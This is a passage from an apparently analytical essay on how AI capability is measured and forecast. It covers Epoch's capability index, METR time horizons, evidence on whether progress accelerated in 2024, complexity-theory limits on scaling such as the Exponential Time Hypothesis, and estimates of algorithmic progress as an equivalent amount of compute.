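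Epoch changed the method on 4 November 2026 to provide better-justified uncertainty estimates and direct comparisons between models, according to Epoch AI's *Our latest work*. The 2025 paper used least squares, which finds the single set of values that comes closest to the scores. The new Bayesian method produces a range of plausible values for every capability, difficulty and slope, and lets some benchmarks be noisier than others. The ECIs of the two models that define the scale have no uncertainty, so every other model's range describes its position relative to them. Forecasters can now judge much better how certain a model's ECI is, but because the S-shaped curve is unchanged, they learn nothing new about whether ten points at the bottom equal ten points at the top.

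Knowing the uncertainty matters most for the strongest models, which have few hard benchmarks left. *A Benchmark Is a Sensor* estimates, using a simplified version of the formula, that a score of 50% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath would put a model's ECI at 161.6, give or take 0.75. A score of 95% would put it at 176, with a larger uncertainty of 4 points either way because the benchmark is nearly saturated.

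### Time horizons

METR's time horizon looks much better suited to talk of doubling, because minutes have a true zero. METR pays skilled people to do a set of tasks, mostly in software, and records how long they take. It then runs a model on the same tasks and fits a curve to its successes. For a task that takes people t minutes, the chance of success is

P = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^α)

This is the ECI formula again, with the logarithm of human time as the difficulty and the logarithm of the time horizon h as the capability.

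By this measure, Claude Opus 4.5 had a time horizon of 293 minutes, and Opus 4.6, released less than eleven weeks later, had one of 719. If capability is proportional to the time horizon, then the gain between these two models was 426 minutes, larger than the 293-minute gain from the first computers to Opus 4.5. Changing the unit or moving the zero doesn't alter this comparison, because both gains change by the same factor.

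Some of the jump may be noise, since METR's estimates for such long tasks are very uncertain. Measured by the length of task that a model completes 80% of the time, the step was only about 40% as large as all the earlier ones combined. But the oddity doesn't depend on one model, because whenever a quantity more than doubles, the latest step is larger than all the earlier ones combined. On the ECI, the same upgrade raised the score by 5 points, from 150 to 155, by Epoch AI's figures. That is about a fifth of the distance from GPT-4 to Opus 4.5.

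METR's own data look just as different on another axis. Epoch AI lists each model's time horizon beside its average score on METR's tasks. It gives Opus 4.5 a time horizon of 289 minutes, close enough to 293 for this purpose.

| Model | Released | Time horizon (minutes) | Average score on METR's tasks | ECI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 5 | 36% | 126 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | June 2024 | 19 | 48% | 130 |
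| o1 | December 2024 | 39 | 56% | 143 |
| o3 | April 2025 | 91 | 65% | 147 |
| GPT-5 | August 2025 | 137 | 70% | 150 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 2025 | 289 | 75% | 150 |

Between GPT-4 and Opus 4.5, the horizon grew 54-fold while the average score roughly doubled. The score rose by about 7 percentage points with each doubling of the horizon. The horizons therefore follow a steep exponential curve over time, while the same models' scores on the same tasks follow a nearly straight line that bends upward around 2024.

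The critic prefers the straight line and suggests that the exponential curve may come from people rather than from AI, because the time a person needs seems to grow exponentially as a task gets harder for them. A question that takes a doctoral student an hour might take a bright schoolchild several weeks of study, but we wouldn't say that the student is hundreds of times better at mathematics. METR found something similar: its own engineers were about ten times faster than the people it had hired at tasks from maintaining METR's code. If less able people take a constant multiple of the time, METR's choice of people would shift every horizon by the same factor without changing the doubling time. It would still be unclear whether twice the time means twice the capability.

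The axis also decides which formula for the return to compute fits. In Epoch AI's 2025 paper, capability C rises with the logarithm of training compute F among models built with the same recipe, and the logarithm of the time horizon rises in step with C:

C = 0.168 · ln(F) + b

horizon = e^(3.69 · C − 4.58)

Together, they make the horizon proportional to F^0.62. Each doubling of training compute adds about 0.12 units to C, whatever the starting level, and multiplies the horizon by about 1.5. For the same models, then, C grows with the logarithm of compute, while the horizon grows as a power of compute. The 0.62 is approximate because the 0.168 is an average over three families of Llama models, Meta's openly available systems, and the separate estimates imply exponents from about 0.44 to 0.74. The 0.62 also holds software fixed, whereas Whitfill and colleagues' rule that the horizon grows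 in proportion to compute includes the better algorithms that investment in compute helps to produce.

The best defence of the exponential curve is that time is a natural unit for work. Employers pay for labour by the hour, so a system that can do tasks twice as long can take on jobs worth twice as much. "Capability" then means economic usefulness, which is what many forecasters care about. On this view, the schoolchild and the doctoral student differ by a factor of hundreds in their ability to answer that question.

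But completing an isolated eight-hour task is different from doing a day's work, which involves unclear instructions, colleagues and half-finished projects. As time horizons rose from about one hour to about five, METR's studies of working software engineers found that the effect of AI tools ranged from making them 20% slower to making them 20% faster. The ECI has the same problem. In November 2026, Epoch tested six models on real tasks from its own staff, and none of them, including the two at the top of the index, met its standard for an employee. The price customers pay for an upgrade may be a better guide to its value than either measure, although it also reflects competition and subsidies.

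### Did progress speed up in 2024?

Whether equal steps on a capability scale represent equal gains matters in practice, because a claim that progress has accelerated is a claim that the steps got bigger. Epoch fitted two joined straight lines to the ECI scores of record-setting models from December 2021 to December 2025. In the best fit, the lines met in April 2024, and the top score rose by about 8 points a year before then and about 15 afterwards. The uncertainty is large because there were only 17 records. The speed-up could be anywhere from 1.3-fold to 3.1-fold, and the lines could meet anywhere from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch also tried a similar detection method on simulated histories with no acceleration, and on average the method wrongly detected an acceleration in 38% of them.

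Epoch AI's *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) compared four measures of capability. Progress accelerated on the ECI, the logarithm of METR's time horizon and an index of mathematics benchmarks, but not on an index built from WeirdML. For the three that accelerated, the best fit used separate lines for reasoning models and earlier models, with the reasoning models improving two to three times as fast. An update with data from September 2026 put the rates at 14 ECI points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others.

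The critic replies that the scale may have stretched. In 2024, benchmark designers began writing many more tests of mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, so the index may have shifted toward the strengths of reasoning models. The newer benchmarks also have slopes about 1.5 times as steep as the older ones. In principle, the ECI formula corrects for this by awarding fewer points for the same rise in score. But the earlier fitting method included a penalty that kept the slopes closer together than the scores alone would suggest, and without it the newer slopes are about twice as steep as the older ones. If Epoch's slope for a newer benchmark is too low, a jump in score earns too many ECI points, and recent progress looks too fast. The November method lets the scores influence how widely slopes vary, which should reduce this error, but Epoch's September figures came before the change.

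Agreement with METR's data might not be independent confirmation, because METR joined a set of short software tasks to a set of longer ones. Longer tasks separate models more sharply. Raising a model's success rate on each step from 90% to 95% raises its success rate on a ten-step task from 35% to 60%. Steady improvement would therefore look faster once models had finished the short set. The critic places that point at an average score of about 25%, close to where the line bends. However, GPT-4 already scored 36% in March 2023 in Epoch's copy of the data, so the most capable models passed that point long before the acceleration, unless the two averages weight the tasks differently.

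WeirdML's results are consistent with both explanations. It is a single benchmark with a gentle slope that covers models from before and after the change, and a stretched scale would explain why it shows no acceleration. Epoch's explanation is that WeirdML gives models only five attempts and no outside tools, and developers haven't been training them for those conditions. Epoch also has only about a year of WeirdML data from before reasoning models, so it could easily have missed a change.

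AI progress probably sped up in 2024, but mainly in programming and mathematics, and nobody can say by how much. Epoch cautions that the acceleration may not extend to tasks whose answers are hard to check automatically. Forecasters therefore can't use the ECI to get the rate of progress for AI in general.

### What a forecaster can still use

Rankings are fairly stable. When Epoch added older models to the data and refitted the index, the largest change was Claude 3 Haiku falling from 97th to 102nd of 149. Models with similar scores are harder to rank. In the September data, the 90% range for Opus 4.5 ran from 148.0 to 152.7, and GPT-5's score of 150 was near the middle of it. Rankings also fail when they compare people or models with very different strengths. *A Four-Axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index* notes that most people score almost perfectly on abstract puzzles and close to chance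 on expert-level science questions, whereas many models do the opposite. No single index can rank people and models correctly on both, so the post extends the ECI's method to four separate skill scores.

Forecasters can safely use ratios only if they name what doubled. Readers can check a claim that the time horizon on METR's tasks doubled. "Capability doubled" could mean a 7-point gain on those tasks, a doubling of the time horizon in minutes, or a change in the odds of winning, and each would imply a different amount of compute.

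Converting progress into compute doesn't require a scale on which "twice as capable" means anything, because a researcher only has to recognise when an old method and a new one perform equally well. Equal scores stay equal under any rescaling, so "worth a doubling of compute" can have a definite meaning on a particular test. The same improvement may be worth a different amount of compute on another test.

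## What happens when a task needs exponentially growing resources?

The same improvement can equal one doubling of compute on one problem and fifty doublings on another. Computer scientists describe the difference exactly by giving each problem a size n, such as the number of switches on a combination lock, and working out how the number of steps an algorithm needs grows with n. A machine's capability is then the largest n it can handle in the time allowed. This scale has a true zero, so "twice as capable" means able to handle problems twice as large.

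Suppose a machine can just finish problems of size 100, and its owner doubles its compute and later doubles it again.

| Steps needed | Size after one doubling | Added by the first doubling | Added by the next doubling |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^n | 101 | 1 | 1 |
| 2^√n | 121 | 21 | 23 |
| n^3 | 126 | 26 | 33 |
| n | 200 | 100 | 200 |

If a task of size n takes 2^√n steps and a machine can handle n = 100, the exponent is √100, or 10. Doubling the compute raises the exponent to 11, so the machine can handle n = 121. If the task takes n^3 steps, each doubling of compute multiplies n by the cube root of 2, an increase of about 26%.

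Doubling resources raises capability, measured as n, by a small fixed amount only when the work grows as 2^n. Capability can be treated as the same quantity as resources only when the work grows in proportion to n. When the work grows as n^3, the return follows a power law with β = 1/3. When it grows as 2^√n, the return is neither logarithmic nor a power law, because each doubling raises n by more units than the last but by a smaller percentage.

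According to rwallace, each doubling of computing power brings the same percentage increase in capability because problems are exponentially difficult. But on a 2^n problem, each doubling adds one unit to n, which is an increase of 1% at n = 100 and only 0.1% at n = 1,000. The percentage stays constant for problems like n^3, which are not exponentially difficult.

### Finding answers and checking them

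rwallace's explanation for the exponential curve was that P differs from NP. P is the set of problems that some algorithm can solve in a number of steps that grows no faster than a fixed power of n, such as n^3. NP is the set of problems for which an algorithm can check a proposed solution that quickly. A computer can easily check a completed sudoku grid of any size, for example, but nobody knows a method that quickly fills in every very large one. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson, in *P vs. NP for Dummies*, gives an informal version of the question, which is whether brute-force search is ever essentially the best algorithm possible.

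Most experts expect that P differs from NP. In October 2026, OpenAI released AI-generated solutions to hundreds of open problems, and Aaronson (2026) noted on his blog that P versus NP was missing, "surely not for lack of trying". In November, Anthropic published a Claude model's proof of Valiant's conjecture, the algebraic counterpart of P ≠ NP, along with a version that passed the proof-checking program Lean. P versus NP itself remains open, according to NDTV's *Claude Claims Breakthrough In 47-Year-Old Math Problem*.

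Even a proof that P differs from NP would not give rwallace an exponential curve. It would show that the hardest problems in NP need more steps than any fixed power of n, but they may need far fewer than 2^n. The travelling salesman problem, which asks for the shortest route through n points, is NP-hard, meaning that a polynomial-time algorithm for it would give one for every problem in NP. Yet when the points lie on a flat map, the best algorithms need only about 2^√n steps, ignoring constants, so each doubling of compute adds more points to the largest solvable problem than the last doubling did.

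P versus NP also concerns exact answers in the worst case. Programs that solve logic problems from chip design can handle some formulas with millions of variables, because those formulas have structure that the hardest ones lack. The essayist Gwern quotes a writer who rejected a very fast AI takeoff, arguing that most interesting real-world problems scale much worse than linearly and citing molecular modelling as an example. The computation needed for exact molecular modelling does grow exponentially, but DeepMind's AlphaFold 2 predicted the shapes of many proteins almost as accurately as laboratory experiments by learning from known structures, without solving the equations exactly.

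### The Exponential Time Hypothesis

rwallace's explanation needed a stronger assumption than P ≠ NP. Russell Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi had proposed one in 1999 for a problem called 3-SAT. A 3-SAT formula is a list of conditions on n true-or-false variables, each of a form like "A is true, or B is false, or C is true", and the task is to find values that meet every condition at once. Their Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH) was that, for some constant ε above zero, no algorithm can solve 3-SAT in 2^(εn) steps.

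If ETH is true, doubling compute can add no more than about 1/ε variables on average, whatever the size of the formula or the algorithm used. Experience seems to support ETH. The best known algorithms take about 1.3^n steps for n variables, so a doubling adds two or three variables. Beame (2024) writes in *ETH, SETH and Fine-Grained Complexity, Lifting* that after more than 50 years of research, the best algorithms for such problems "barely improve on brute force".

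In October 2026, AI models from OpenAI and Anthropic refuted ETH. Both models found their algorithms on 16 October and the companies published them ten days later, according to Tamindir's *Yapay Zekanın 27 Yıllık Bilgisayar Bilimi Hipotezini Çürüttüğü İddia Edildi* (2026). Brunner, Demaine and colleagues (2026), in *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH*, give the number of steps as

2^(O(n · log log n / √log n))

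The O hides a constant multiplier. Computer scientists call this a 2^o(n) algorithm, where o(n) is any quantity that becomes negligible compared with n as n grows. The exponent here is n divided by something that grows without limit, but extremely slowly. Aaronson gives the exponent more roughly as n/√log n. If the hidden constant were 1 and the logarithm were in base 2, doubling the compute would add about √log n variables. That is between 4 and 5 when n is a million, about 6 when n is a trillion, and 100 only when n is about 2^10,000.

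So in the limit, the number of variables that a doubling of computing power adds rises, but very slowly. Brunner and colleagues propose returning to the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Stearns and Hunt put forward in 1990. It allows the new algorithms but rules out much faster ones, such as an algorithm that takes 2^(n^0.99) steps. If it is true, the number of variables that a doubling adds grows more slowly than any power of n, even n^0.01. Brunner and colleagues also show that many results based on ETH still hold in a slightly weaker form under this hypothesis. For example, ETH implied that 3-SAT needs about 2^√n steps even for planar formulas, which can be drawn as a network without crossing lines. The Satisfiability Hypothesis implies that 3-SAT needs more than 2^(n^0.49) steps for these formulas.

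The speed-up carries over to some other problems. For example, vertex cover, which asks for the fewest points in a network that together touch every link, translates into 3-SAT with a number of variables roughly proportional to the number of points. But according to *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026), there is no known translation of this kind for several problems whose solutions must form one connected piece. Expressing "connected" in the natural way takes about n log n variables, and the extra factor of log n more than cancels the saving.

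The new algorithms don't help anyone solve a formula today. An asymptotic result describes what happens as n grows without limit, not how large n must be before the new method is faster. Majdoddin (2026), in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*, calculated this size for formulas with as many conditions as variables. Anthropic's algorithm, which counts all the solutions, would be faster than the best earlier ones only from about 2^33,858 conditions. Majdoddin lowered this to about 2^420 within days, which is still far more than the roughly 2^266 atoms in the observable universe. For 3-SAT in general, the estimate is still 2^(8.6 billion) variables.

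Tuning the constants cannot close the gap. Majdoddin proved that no algorithm with the same grid structure as Anthropic's can win on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables. OpenAI's algorithm has a different structure, but its constants mean that it starts to win only at even larger sizes. Lipton (2010) called such methods *galactic algorithms*, because they have excellent asymptotic behaviour but nobody ever uses them to compute anything. Impagliazzo told AFP that he expected no immediate consequences for almost anyone outside his field (The Standard, *Shock, vindication, regret*, 2026).

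The same thing happens with problems that don't need exponential resources. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list of n add up to zero, and researchers long believed it needed about n^2 steps. Aaronson reports that in October 2026, Virginia Williams and Josh Alman solved it in about n^1.9992 steps, with a crucial idea from an Anthropic model. For a list of a million numbers, doubling compute used to make room for about 414,200 more numbers, and now makes room for about 414,400. Ignoring constants, the new method is at least twice as fast only for lists of 2^1,250 numbers or more.

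### RSA-129

Factoring shows that a better algorithm can also change how much computing power a problem takes at sizes people care about. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers whose product is a large public number. In 1977, Martin Gardner's column in *Scientific American* printed a message encrypted with a 129-digit number. Ron Rivest, one of RSA's inventors, estimated that factoring a number of about that size would take 40 quadrillion years.

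In April 1994, Derek Atkins, Michael Graff, Arjen Lenstra and Paul Leyland announced the factors. About 600 volunteers had spent eight months on the main part of the calculation, which took about 5,000 MIPS-years. One MIPS-year is the work a computer does in a year at a million instructions a second.

Rivest's 40 quadrillion years exaggerates how much algorithms improved, because his estimate was far too high even for methods that people knew about at the time. The inventors' own paper on RSA, published in 1978, gives a formula for a method devised by Richard Schroeppel. To factor a number N, it needs about

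e^√(ln N · ln ln N)

steps. For 129 digits this is about 7 × 10^17 steps, or 23,000 years at a million steps a second. The 1994 calculation used about 5,000 years of roughly comparable work. Over those 17 years, mathematicians found practical methods that lived up to the formula, and computers became faster and far more numerous.

The team used the quadratic sieve, which Carl Pomerance invented in 1981 and whose running time follows the same formula. It collects a huge number of small arithmetic facts about N, which many computers can search for separately, and then combines them to find the factors. In the 2010 comment that mentioned RSA-129, JoshuaZ also credited the number field sieve, a newer method whose running time grows more slowly still, but the 1994 team did not use it. In 1996, another team used the number field sieve to factor a 130-digit number with a fraction of the computer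 time.

The simplest method of factoring a number N, trial division, tests possible divisors one by one and can take about √N steps. For each factoring method, the formula for the number of steps shows how many more digits N can have when compute doubles, ignoring constants.

| Method | Digits added at 129 digits | Digits added at 300 digits |
|---|---|---|
| Trial division | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Quadratic sieve | 3.7 | 5.4 |
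| Number field sieve | 4.9 | 8.0 |

With trial division, each doubling of compute adds the same small amount to the length of number that can be factored, as rwallace's explanation requires. With the other methods, each doubling adds more as the numbers get longer. The benefit of switching methods therefore depends on the length of the number. By the same formulas, replacing trial division with the quadratic sieve is equivalent to about 14 doublings of compute for a 20-digit number and about 150 for a 129-digit one. Some improvements to neural networks also help more at larger scale.

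Factoring may be an unusually favourable case. Unlike 3-SAT, it is probably not among the hardest problems in NP, so researchers had more room to find fast methods.

### How often do algorithms improve this much?

In *How Fast Do Algorithms Improve?*, Sherry and Thompson (2021) tried to avoid picking favourable cases by taking 113 problems that at least one of 57 textbooks treated as important. They traced the algorithms for each problem through more than 1,137 research papers, and counted a new algorithm as an improvement only if it reduced how fast the worst-case number of steps grows with problem size n. On average, each problem had 1.44 improvements after its first algorithm.

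They converted the improvements into yearly rates for 110 of the problems and compared them with the growth in processor performance from 1978 to 2017.

| Problem size n | Share of problems where algorithms beat hardware | Median yearly improvement from algorithms |
|---|---|---|
| 1 thousand | 18% | 6% |
| 1 million | 30% | 15% |
| 1 billion | 43% | 28% |

Progress varied widely around these medians. Just under half of the problems had little or no improvement at any of these sizes, while 14% improved by more than 1,000% a year, usually because someone replaced an exponential algorithm with a polynomial one. For example, the obvious way to find the search tree with the fastest average lookup takes exponential time. In 1971, Donald Knuth found a method that takes about n^2 steps, and in the same year Hu and Tucker found one that takes about n log n steps for trees that keep every item at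 the end of a branch. At large sizes, no growth in hardware could have matched the speedup from moving to polynomial time.

*The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress* (2026) reports that about half of the problems already have algorithms that nobody can improve asymptotically, so a lack of improvement doesn't always mean that researchers failed. Sorting by comparing pairs of items is one of these problems, because any such method needs about n log n comparisons in the worst case. For these problems, rwallace's intuition is right in one respect, since further progress requires either more compute or accepting approximate answers.

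Sherry and Thompson also checked whether better growth rates come with large hidden constants, as they do in the new 3-SAT algorithms. For the 65% of problems where they could count the steps, they found virtually no systematic increase in the constants. Galactic algorithms therefore seem to be exceptions. But the check leaves out the other 35% of problems, and Sherry and Thompson concede that the steps of complicated algorithms are harder to count and that these algorithms may have larger constants.

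Algorithmic progress is also hard to time. Hardware improved fairly smoothly, while a typical algorithm stayed the same for years and then improved suddenly. The median problem's rate of 15% a year averages many years of no progress with a few years of large gains, so it is a poor guide to how much the algorithm for any one problem will improve next year.

Studies of particular fields tend to report larger gains from algorithms. Katja Grace compared gains from hardware and algorithms in chess, Go, physics simulation, integer programming (finding the best plan when quantities must be whole numbers) and SAT solving. She found that gains from algorithms were roughly 50% to 100% as large as those from hardware, according to *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (2020). Grace advised treating these figures as optimistic, because people notice fields that are progressing quickly,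 and progress is often faster where it is easy to measure.

Physicists use the Poisson equation to calculate such things as electric fields. According to *Research and Education in Computational Science and Engineering* (2016), better algorithms for solving it on a three-dimensional grid matched the speedup from 24 doublings of hardware over the same period, a factor of about 16 million. That figure is for a grid with 64 points along each side. An early method, a form of Gaussian elimination, takes about m^7 steps for a grid with m points along each side, and the best method takes about m^3. The speedup is therefore about m^4, which is 2^24 when m is 64 and 2^28 when m is 128. With twice the compute needed for 64 points per side, the early method can handle about 71 and the best method about 81.

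Sherry and Thompson studied only algorithms that always give the exact answer. AI systems almost never offer that guarantee, and approximate algorithms can bring gains many orders of magnitude larger, according to *The Impact of Approximation on Algorithmic Progress*. The record of exact algorithms may therefore understate how much AI can gain from better methods.

### When does the rest of the job set the limit?

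rwallace's other explanation was Amdahl's law, which gives the effect on a whole job of a breakthrough in one part. If a part takes a share p of the original time and becomes s times faster, the whole job becomes

1 / ((1 − p) + p/s)

times faster. rwallace's argument assumed that p is small, such as 5%. When p is 95%, the whole job can become up to 20 times as fast.

The factoring of RSA-129 had a bottleneck of this kind. Volunteers spent eight months collecting arithmetic facts, and then a single parallel computer took 45 hours to combine them. Collecting took more than 99% of the time, but recruiting more volunteers could have made the whole job at most about 130 times as fast, because the 45 hours of combining would have remained.

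This limit holds when the job is fixed, every part is necessary and the other parts stay as slow as before. It weakens if people can change the job. In 1988, the computer scientist John Gustafson pointed out that people with faster computers usually run larger problems. The part that speeds up often grows with the problem while the slow part hardly grows, so the slow part becomes a smaller share of the work. Sometimes a new method removes a slow part, as AlphaFold 2 did for scientists who had needed months of laboratory work to find a protein's shape.

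Even when the job stays fixed, Amdahl's law doesn't produce rwallace's steady curve if breakthroughs keep coming. Suppose a job has twenty parts that take equal time, and researchers make them ten times faster one after another. The first breakthrough speeds up the whole job by about 5%. Each later one gives a larger speedup, reaching 45% for the last, because by then the one remaining slow part takes about a third of the remaining time. After that, the whole job is ten times faster than it was at the start.

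The law matters most when one essential part stays hard to improve for a long time. Chip design was one of rwallace's favourite examples of steady doublings. If engineers' thinking takes up half the time needed to design a chip, faster computers alone can at most halve that time. An AI that took over the thinking would remove that limit, but factories would still take months to make each new chip.

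## How is better software converted into an equivalent amount of computing power?

Computer scientists can calculate how many doublings of compute a better factoring method is equivalent to, because they know roughly how many steps each method takes. Nobody has a formula like this for training a language model, so researchers measure how much compute different training recipes need to reach the same score. A recipe consists of a model design, a training procedure and a body of data, and an improvement in any of these counts as software progress.

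### Comparing two recipes

Suppose a researcher trains several models with the same recipe but different amounts of compute, then plots their test scores against the logarithm of compute. The line through the points is the recipe's compute-capability curve. Suppose an old recipe gains 10 points for every tenfold increase in compute, and a new recipe scores higher at every amount of compute.

| Training compute (FLOP) | Old recipe's score | New recipe's score |
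|---|---|---|
| 10^24 | 50 | 57 |
| 2 × 10^24 | 53 | 60 |
| 10^25 | 60 | 67 |
| 5 × 10^25 | 67 | 74 |

The old recipe needs 10^25 FLOP to score 60, and the new one needs 2 × 10^24. The old recipe needs five times as much compute for the same score, so the new recipe has a compute-equivalent gain of 5. On the graph, the new curve is the old curve shifted left by a factor of 5.

A model's effective compute is its actual training compute multiplied by its recipe's efficiency gain over an older recipe. If the new recipe reaches a score of 67 with a fifth of the compute the old one needs, its gain is 5, and a model trained with it on 10^25 FLOP has an effective compute of 5 × 10^25 FLOP. Gains multiply, so if a third recipe needs a third of the new recipe's compute, its gain over the old one is 15. If developers use four times as much compute each year and their recipes become three times as efficient,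 effective compute grows twelvefold a year, or about 3.6 doublings.

The transformer, a neural network design introduced in 2017, soon dominated language modelling. *Algorithmic progress in language models* (Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues, 2024) estimates that its gain over earlier designs was equivalent to 7.2 times as much compute, or nearly three doublings. The estimate is rough, with a 95% interval from 3.3 to 45.7.

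### What is true by definition

Capability and effective compute match perfectly in the example only because the definition makes them match. The researcher chose 5 because it makes the old recipe's curve reproduce the new recipe's scores. If the new recipe had scored 80 with 10^25 FLOP, the researcher would have chosen 100, and the match would have been just as good.

In symbols, let f be the old recipe's curve, R a model's training compute and C its capability. The gain G is the number that satisfies

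C = f(G × R)

No result can contradict this equation, as long as the old recipe could reach C with some amount of compute. If a forecaster calculates effective compute from capability, the two will rise together by definition, so reporting that they did adds no information. The same was true of the combination lock when capability meant the number of settings tried.

The claim can be tested by measuring the gain in one setting and using it to predict results in another. If the gain is 5 at a score of 60, for example, the new recipe should score 74 with 5 × 10^25 FLOP. If it scores 80 instead, the old recipe would need 10^27 FLOP to match it, so the gain at that size is 20. The gain may also differ between tests. A recipe that saves four fifths of the compute on mathematics might save none on translation.

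Ho and colleagues tested whether the gain from better software varies with compute, using data on 231 language models from 2012 to 2023. They compared about 90 versions of their formula by leaving out one model at a time and predicting its result from the others. Versions in which software also changed how steeply performance rises with compute predicted almost as well as the version with a constant gain, so these data don't settle whether the gain is constant. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) did find gains that grow with scale in its training experiments. The lab MIT FutureTech notes that, if gains grow this way, progress can look exponential when measured against one old training recipe and zero when measured against another.

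Estimates that multiply together many years of gains also depend on training runs that nobody has carried out. At the average rate that Ho and colleagues found, software progress from 2014 to 2023 was worth about 22,000 times as much compute. Checking this directly would mean giving a 2014 training recipe 22,000 times the compute of a 2023 recipe and seeing whether they performed equally well. No comparison in their data shows even a 10,000-fold reduction in compute.

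### Two ways to estimate the yearly gain

The most direct method is to fix a score and track the least compute needed to reach it over time. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* did this for image recognition and found that later programs could match AlexNet, the leading image classifier of 2012, with 44 times less compute.

This method requires knowing the training compute of several models of nearly equal ability, but companies often keep those figures secret. When there are few models, chance differences between them can dominate the result. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after xAI released Grok 4, and GPT-5 performed about as well with roughly a fifth of the training compute. Epoch AI points out that a careless analyst could read this as a fivefold efficiency gain every month, or about 240 million-fold (5^12) in a year.

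The other method is to fit a formula that contains compute, capability and time. Ho and colleagues took Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law, dropped the constant floor, and let each parameter and each token of training text count for more every year:

L = A / (N · n^t)^α + B / (D · d^t)^β

As before, N counts parameters and D counts training tokens. Time in years is t, and A, B, α and β are constants. If n is 1.5, one parameter is equivalent to 1.5 parameters a year earlier, and d is the corresponding factor for tokens. Since training compute is proportional to N × D, effective compute grows by a factor of n × d each year.

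Ho and colleagues found that the compute needed to reach a given loss halved every 8.4 months, with a 95% interval of 4.5 to 14.3 months. This is a gain of about 2.7 times a year, usually rounded to 3. When they pooled the ten versions of the formula that predicted best, the interval widened to 1.5 to 17.6 months, which corresponds to yearly gains from about 250 times down to 1.6 times. Their estimate covers pretraining up to 2023, before reasoning models.

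*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026) lists two similar estimates beside this one. Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, guessed about 4 times a year, and a study of falling AI prices found about 3. The price study is weaker support than its figure suggests, because it measured the cost of running finished models, not training them.

Epoch AI's *Rosetta Stone* paper models capability as C = k · ln(F) + b, where F is training compute and better software raises b. Raising b by Δb divides the compute needed for the same capability by e^(Δb/k). Among the most capable models of their time, b rose by 0.297 a year, and k averaged 0.168 across three Llama families, so better software divided the compute needed by e^1.77, or about 6, each year. Because k is in the exponent, a modest error in it changes the result a lot. Using k from Llama 2 alone gives a factor of 4 a year,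 and Llama 3.1 alone gives 20.

Epoch also tried other methods on the same collection of 179 models and 38 benchmarks.

| Method | Yearly gain | Range |
|---|---|---|
| k from the Llama families, most capable models | 6 | 1 to 50 |
| k from the Llama families, most efficient models | 9 | 3 to 40 |
| k from one line through all models, most capable models | 2.7 | 1.1 to 6.5 |
| Compute and release date fitted together | 20 | 7 to 40 |
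| Fixed capability, falling compute | 10 | 2 to 400 |

The estimate of 2.7 is probably too low. Later models tend to have both more compute and better software, so a single line fitted to all of them attributes some of the gains from software to compute. Including both compute and date in the fit should avoid this, but the two have risen so closely together that their effects can hardly be separated.

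Differences in software between companies cause a similar error. Ho and colleagues assumed that all companies have equally good software at any given time. If companies with worse software use extra compute to keep up, compute seems to help less than it really does, and the fit attributes too much progress to software. If the companies with the best software also train the largest models, the fit attributes too little. Parker Whitfill, one of the forecasters who modelled the time horizon, argued that the true rate of software progress could be as much as nine times slower than Ho and colleagues' estimate.

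### Catching up and moving ahead

Some of the disagreement comes from measuring two different things. Catch-up progress is the fall in the compute needed to reach an ability that some model already has. Frontier progress is the ability that better software adds to the strongest models at a given amount of compute. If better software simply shifted the curve of ability against compute to the left, both measures would give the same multiplier.

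Catching up is easier than leading because followers know that the goal is possible and may learn how the leader reached it. They can also use distillation, training a small model to imitate the answers of a larger one. DistilBERT, an early example, kept 97% of the abilities of a language model called BERT while using 3% of its training compute. This gain of about 33 times leaves out the compute used to train BERT. With that included, the total was 103% of the original compute.

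Epoch AI notes that distillation also fits the definition of effective compute poorly. If the largest model so far used 10^25 FLOP, distillation can give its abilities to a model trained with less compute, but it doesn't let a developer use another 10^25 FLOP to get abilities that no model yet has. In the two-recipe example, the new curve would shift left but stop at the old recipe's highest score.

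The best-known high estimate of catch-up progress is *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025), from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which works on the risks of advanced AI. MIRI used models from 2023 to 2025 and an index that averages ten common benchmarks. For each of a series of scores on the index, it drew a trend line through the models that had reached that score with less compute than any earlier model. The weighted average of these trends was about a 60-fold reduction in compute per year, and the median was 16-fold. MIRI expected a 20-fold reduction over the following year, with an 80% interval from 2 to 200.

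The slopes of the lines varied enormously. One was about 30,000 times a year, partly because its line began with Grok 3, which used a very large amount of compute, and Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet reached the same level about a week later with far less. Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind, a co-author of the *Rosetta Stone* paper, objected that Grok 3 and the largest Llama 3.1 model were largely responsible for the result, since many people think their developers used huge amounts of compute to make up for inefficient training methods. When MIRI's analyst removed both models, the weighted average fell only to 44 and the median stayed at 16, and Shah withdrew that claim.

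Shah's other objections still stand. Newer models have had more training aimed at the benchmarks, and benchmark questions leak into training data over time. Many newer models also reason at length before answering, which replaces some training compute with inference compute that the analysis doesn't count. But Shah agreed that 3 times a year is too low for catch-up. For one DeepSeek model, MIRI's analyst forecast that a developer could match its score a year later with a twentieth of the compute, and Shah forecast about a thirteenth. They disagreed mostly about how much of that reduction in compute would be real progress.

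Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, measured both kinds of progress in one dataset of 809 models released between October 2022 and March 2025. They modelled scores on MMLU-Pro, a test of academic knowledge and reasoning, as a function of training compute, release period and developer. Between the first and last periods, the software improvements that all developers shared raised scores as much as using 7.5 times the training compute would have. The midpoints of those periods are about 19 months apart, so the improvements were equivalent to multiplying compute by roughly 3.5 each year.

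Catch-up was much faster. The compute that major developers needed to score 15%, after adjusting for guessing, fell 50-fold. When Mertens and colleagues included small developers, it fell almost 8,000-fold. Over the roughly two years of data, these gains average about 7-fold and 90-fold a year, so including small developers raises the annual catch-up rate by more than a factor of ten.

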